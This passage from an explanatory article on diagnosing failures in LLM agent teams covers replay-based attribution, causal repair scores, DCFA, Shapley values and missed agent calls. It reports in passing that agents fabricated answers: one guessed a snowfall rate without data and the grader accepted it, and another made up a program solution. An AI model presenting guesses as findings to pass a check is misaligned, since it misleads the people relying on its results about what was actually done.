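Conditions outside the agent team may change between the original run and a replay. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Tools with lasting effects are a bigger problem, because a developer can't issue a real refund again for every replay. The developer needs a copy of the environment that can be reset.

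The correction can also reveal too much. If the new message contained the answer to the whole task, a successful rerun would show very little about whether the original step caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) limits this by allowing one replacement action and deleting its free-text explanations, so that the model proposing the correction can't pass hints to the agent that continues.

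### Why one rerun is not enough

Suppose a team would succeed in 30 percent of reruns from any step, even with nothing changed. A developer tries one edit at each of ten steps and reruns once from each. Even if none of the edits improves the odds, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent, so the developer will almost certainly mistake some step for a decisive one.

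Requiring at least four successes in five reruns per step is much stricter. A useless edit then passes only 3 percent of the time, but across ten steps the chance that at least one passes is still 27 percent. The developer should therefore test the most promising step again with new runs.

A success rate of 30 percent without any correction is realistic. Canale and Soulis studied single agents working in a simulated online shop and kept 62 failures that seldom turned into successes when rerun from the agent's first irreversible action. When they replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step instead, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. They therefore score a correction as

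causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

with five continuations for each rate.

Luan and colleagues found similar instability in agent teams, even with the model's temperature set to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the most likely token every time. They reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that a hosted model's output can vary even at this setting, because the number of requests a server processes together slightly changes its arithmetic.

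Repetition makes long runs expensive to test. If a run has n steps, continuing from step t takes another n − t steps. Testing every step k times therefore takes about

k × n(n − 1) / 2

live steps. With five repeats, a run of 10 steps needs 225 and a run of 100 steps needs 24,750, so a run ten times as long costs 110 times as much. Comparison runs with the original message double both figures. If every agent also rereads the full history at each step, the amount of text to process grows roughly with the cube of the length.

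Replaying only the steps most likely to matter can save money. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trains a program to predict which events a replay would show to be important. In kinds of trace the program had not seen before, its top five choices included an average of 93 percent of those events. Such predictions are useful for deciding where to look, but they don't test whether a step was responsible.

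Chen and colleagues replayed at most three candidate steps and watched only the next three steps of each continuation. This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, which is about seven more correct runs out of 220. Replays this short can show that an agent has stopped making a particular mistake, but not that the team would have finished the task.

### What the replays found

Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures from three agent frameworks and compared several ways of repairing them.

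| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | 3 | 6.9% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with a repair instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

The targeted method did far better with fewer attempts, so luck alone can't explain its advantage. But it differed from the random replays in both the choice of step and the repair instruction, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

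A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original fault. One team had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but it couldn't get the weather records. In a full rerun, it still had no records and guessed 30 percent from general historical patterns. The grader accepted the answer.

Ma and colleagues edited the messages of the agent that coordinates the team, ran each edited version three times, and counted the suspected fault as confirmed if at least two runs succeeded. On web and file tasks, this confirmed 15 to 35 percent of the suspected faults they tested, depending on the task set. Another 29 to 67 percent were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the new instruction. Requiring two successes guards against a single lucky run, but if a team would succeed 30 percent of the time without the edit, a useless edit would pass this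 test 22 percent of the time.

Even careful replays may not leave one responsible step. Canale and Soulis asked 13 language models to diagnose a run in which the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. These are three of the corrections the models proposed:

| Correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up another order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
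| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
| Step 43: write a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

Nine models chose step 43, and for each of them the change to the email worked in at least four of five runs. But if the effect at step 34 is real, the earliest correction is at or before that step, and the majority chose too late a step. The change at step 42 did harm because the original refund was correct.

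Across all 62 failures, the best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 40 to 63. Proposing a good correction is a different skill from choosing the step that other models would choose. GPT-6 Astra's choice of step matched the other models' choices most often, but it came eighth for causal repair. However, the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking.

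Other methods use replay less directly. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses it to label training data for a smaller model, which then diagnoses new failures from their logs. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three replacements for each step of a single agent's run and reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures. But it reruns the later steps only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of those repairs. For the other 354, a language model predicts the outcome.

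### DCFA reasons about reruns

In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the log and the correct answer and predicts what would probably have happened. The method never reruns the agent team.

The model first reads the whole log and lists anything that looks wrong, including small deviations that the team might have recovered from. It then builds a *dependency graph* around them, drawing an arrow from one step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses the graph and the log to make a first guess at the decisive step.

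It then examines the guess locally. The model writes a corrected version of every step. To evaluate step i, it combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after i, predicts the final answer, and measures how similar that answer is to the correct one. If S(i) is this similarity, the credit for step i is

S(i) − S(i − 1)

The method starts from its first guess and follows the arrows forwards and backwards to the neighbours with the most credit. It stops when no neighbour has positive credit. The model then makes its final choice from the collected steps.

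Unlike replays, these predicted runs keep the later messages as they were, so an agent that repeated an early mistake still repeats it after the correction. The model has to estimate how much this affects the answer. The credit also depends on the order in which steps are corrected. If fixing either of two steps would be enough, the earlier one gets all the credit, because the answer is already right when the method reaches the later one.

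In one Who&When log, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short program. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on at step 9, and another agent made up a solution at step 12. DCFA selected step 12 as the responsible step because correcting it brought the predicted answer closest to the right one. That may well be correct, but a replay could have tested whether the last agent would still have made up a solution if the browsing agent had returned complete definitions.

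Across six language models, DCFA identified the right step in an average of 44.8 percent of the logs from algorithm-built teams, compared with 32.3 percent for the next-best method tested. On the longer Magentic-One logs, the figures were 20.7 and 16.7 percent. The local reasoning added only about two correct identifications in each set and increased the running time from 32 to 300 seconds, so most of the improvement came from the first stage, which includes the graph.

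*FALAT* (2026) also avoids a rerun by asking a model whether the final answer would become correct if only one step were corrected. Both methods can analyse a log when nobody can restore the original system. But their accuracy scores measure agreement with human annotators, who hadn't rerun the teams either.

### When agents share the responsibility

Replaying one step at a time gives odd results if two steps caused a failure together. Shah uses an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method lets the agent choose again at a step instead of correcting it. The published total implies that each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent chooses again.

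In the recorded run, both steps went wrong. Rerunning from the earlier step also repeats the later one, so the failure rate drops from 100 percent to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, an effect of 0.91. Rerunning only the later step reduces it to 30 percent, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, although rerunning both steps reduces the failure rate by only 0.91.

Shah offers two answers to this. The *point of commitment* is the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. It is a practical estimate of Chen and colleagues' point of no return, since nobody can check every possible continuation. The other answer is the Shapley value, with steps in place of modules. Here each step should get

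½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

Shah's estimates from random samples were 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for a third step that had no influence. This confirms that the calculation works when the answer is known, but Shah tested it only on artificial runs of this kind.

Several papers apply Shapley values to whole agents. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses them to find the agent that hurts a team's performance, but works from saved logs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that rerunning altered teams becomes expensive and unstable. For very large simulated populations, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version of the Shapley formula that gradually increases all the agents' influence and adds up each one's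 effect along the way. It handles about 1,670 times as many agents as earlier work.

Shapley values help most when agents can stand in for one another, as MOW and VERIFY could in Hearsay-II. Suppose two search agents each find a vital document 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. Together they find it 96 percent of the time. Removing either agent lowers that rate by only 16 points, even though the team never finds the document without at least one of them. Each agent's Shapley value is 48 points, the average of the 80 points it adds when it joins first and the 16 it adds when it joins second.

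A developer would need about 65 runs of the full team and 65 with one agent removed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop from 96 to 80 percent. With only a few reruns, both search agents could look useless.

The same thing can happen with mistakes. If both search agents report the same outdated price, correcting one report may change nothing, because the planner can still use the other. DCFA's graph would have trouble here too. Neither report was necessary for the planner's mistake, so neither should get an arrow under DCFA's rule.

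### The agent that nobody called

Sometimes a run fails because an agent never acted. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which the coordinator kept planning and never called the browsing agent, so the team collected no evidence. The browsing agent wrote nothing, so it has no step to correct. The coordinator's messages are in the log, but each may look like sensible planning.

Neither definition of the decisive step handles this well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* separates harmful actions, which put the goal out of reach, from omissions, in which an agent stops while the goal is still reachable, so there is no point of no return. Of 596 failed customer-service runs by a single agent, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66. In the others, the label by convention marks where the agent stopped, which helps explain why a rule that always chose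 the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time.

Replay can still help, because a developer can replace a recorded action with the missing one. In 17 of the failures Canale and Soulis studied, the agent had never opened any of the images attached to the task. These failures were easier to repair, with an average gain of 50.2 points, compared with 27.6 points for failures in which the agent had looked at the images. Two of the diagnosing models couldn't process images but did about as well as the others, since a good correction was often just to tell the agent to look. The repair shows which action was missing, but it doesn't identify a responsible step, because the agent could have opened the image at many different steps.

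Calling the idle agent may not fix the run either. When Ma and colleagues edited a run so that the coordinator sent the browsing agent to the bottom of an article, the agent failed because it had no command to scroll there. After they added one, the same kind of edit worked. The missing command was therefore a second fault, which nobody could have seen while the agent was idle.

To find a missing call, a developer needs a description of what should have happened, like the one in Hudlicka and Lesser's diagnosis module. Nobody appears to have written a general equivalent for agent teams, but some benchmarks contain parts of it. The customer-service benchmark in *Structural Baselines* has a correct list of actions and a target database state. Ma and colleagues had a language model turn human solutions into up to five milestones per task, then checked which a run had reached. *Counterfactual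 Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) expresses outcomes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "someone eventually checks the order".

Milestones describe results, so detecting a missing call also requires a record of which agent can produce each result. For the run with the idle browsing agent, a developer could write that the team must open the article, follow its link to a research paper and read the award number there, and that only the browsing agent can open web pages. A program could then find that the team missed the first milestone and that the browsing agent never acted. It could direct the developer to the coordinator's choice of which agent to call.

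This would be fairly easy for a team that does the same kind of job every day. For open-ended research, someone would have to write new milestones for each question, and a team that found the award number in a public database would appear to have skipped two steps.
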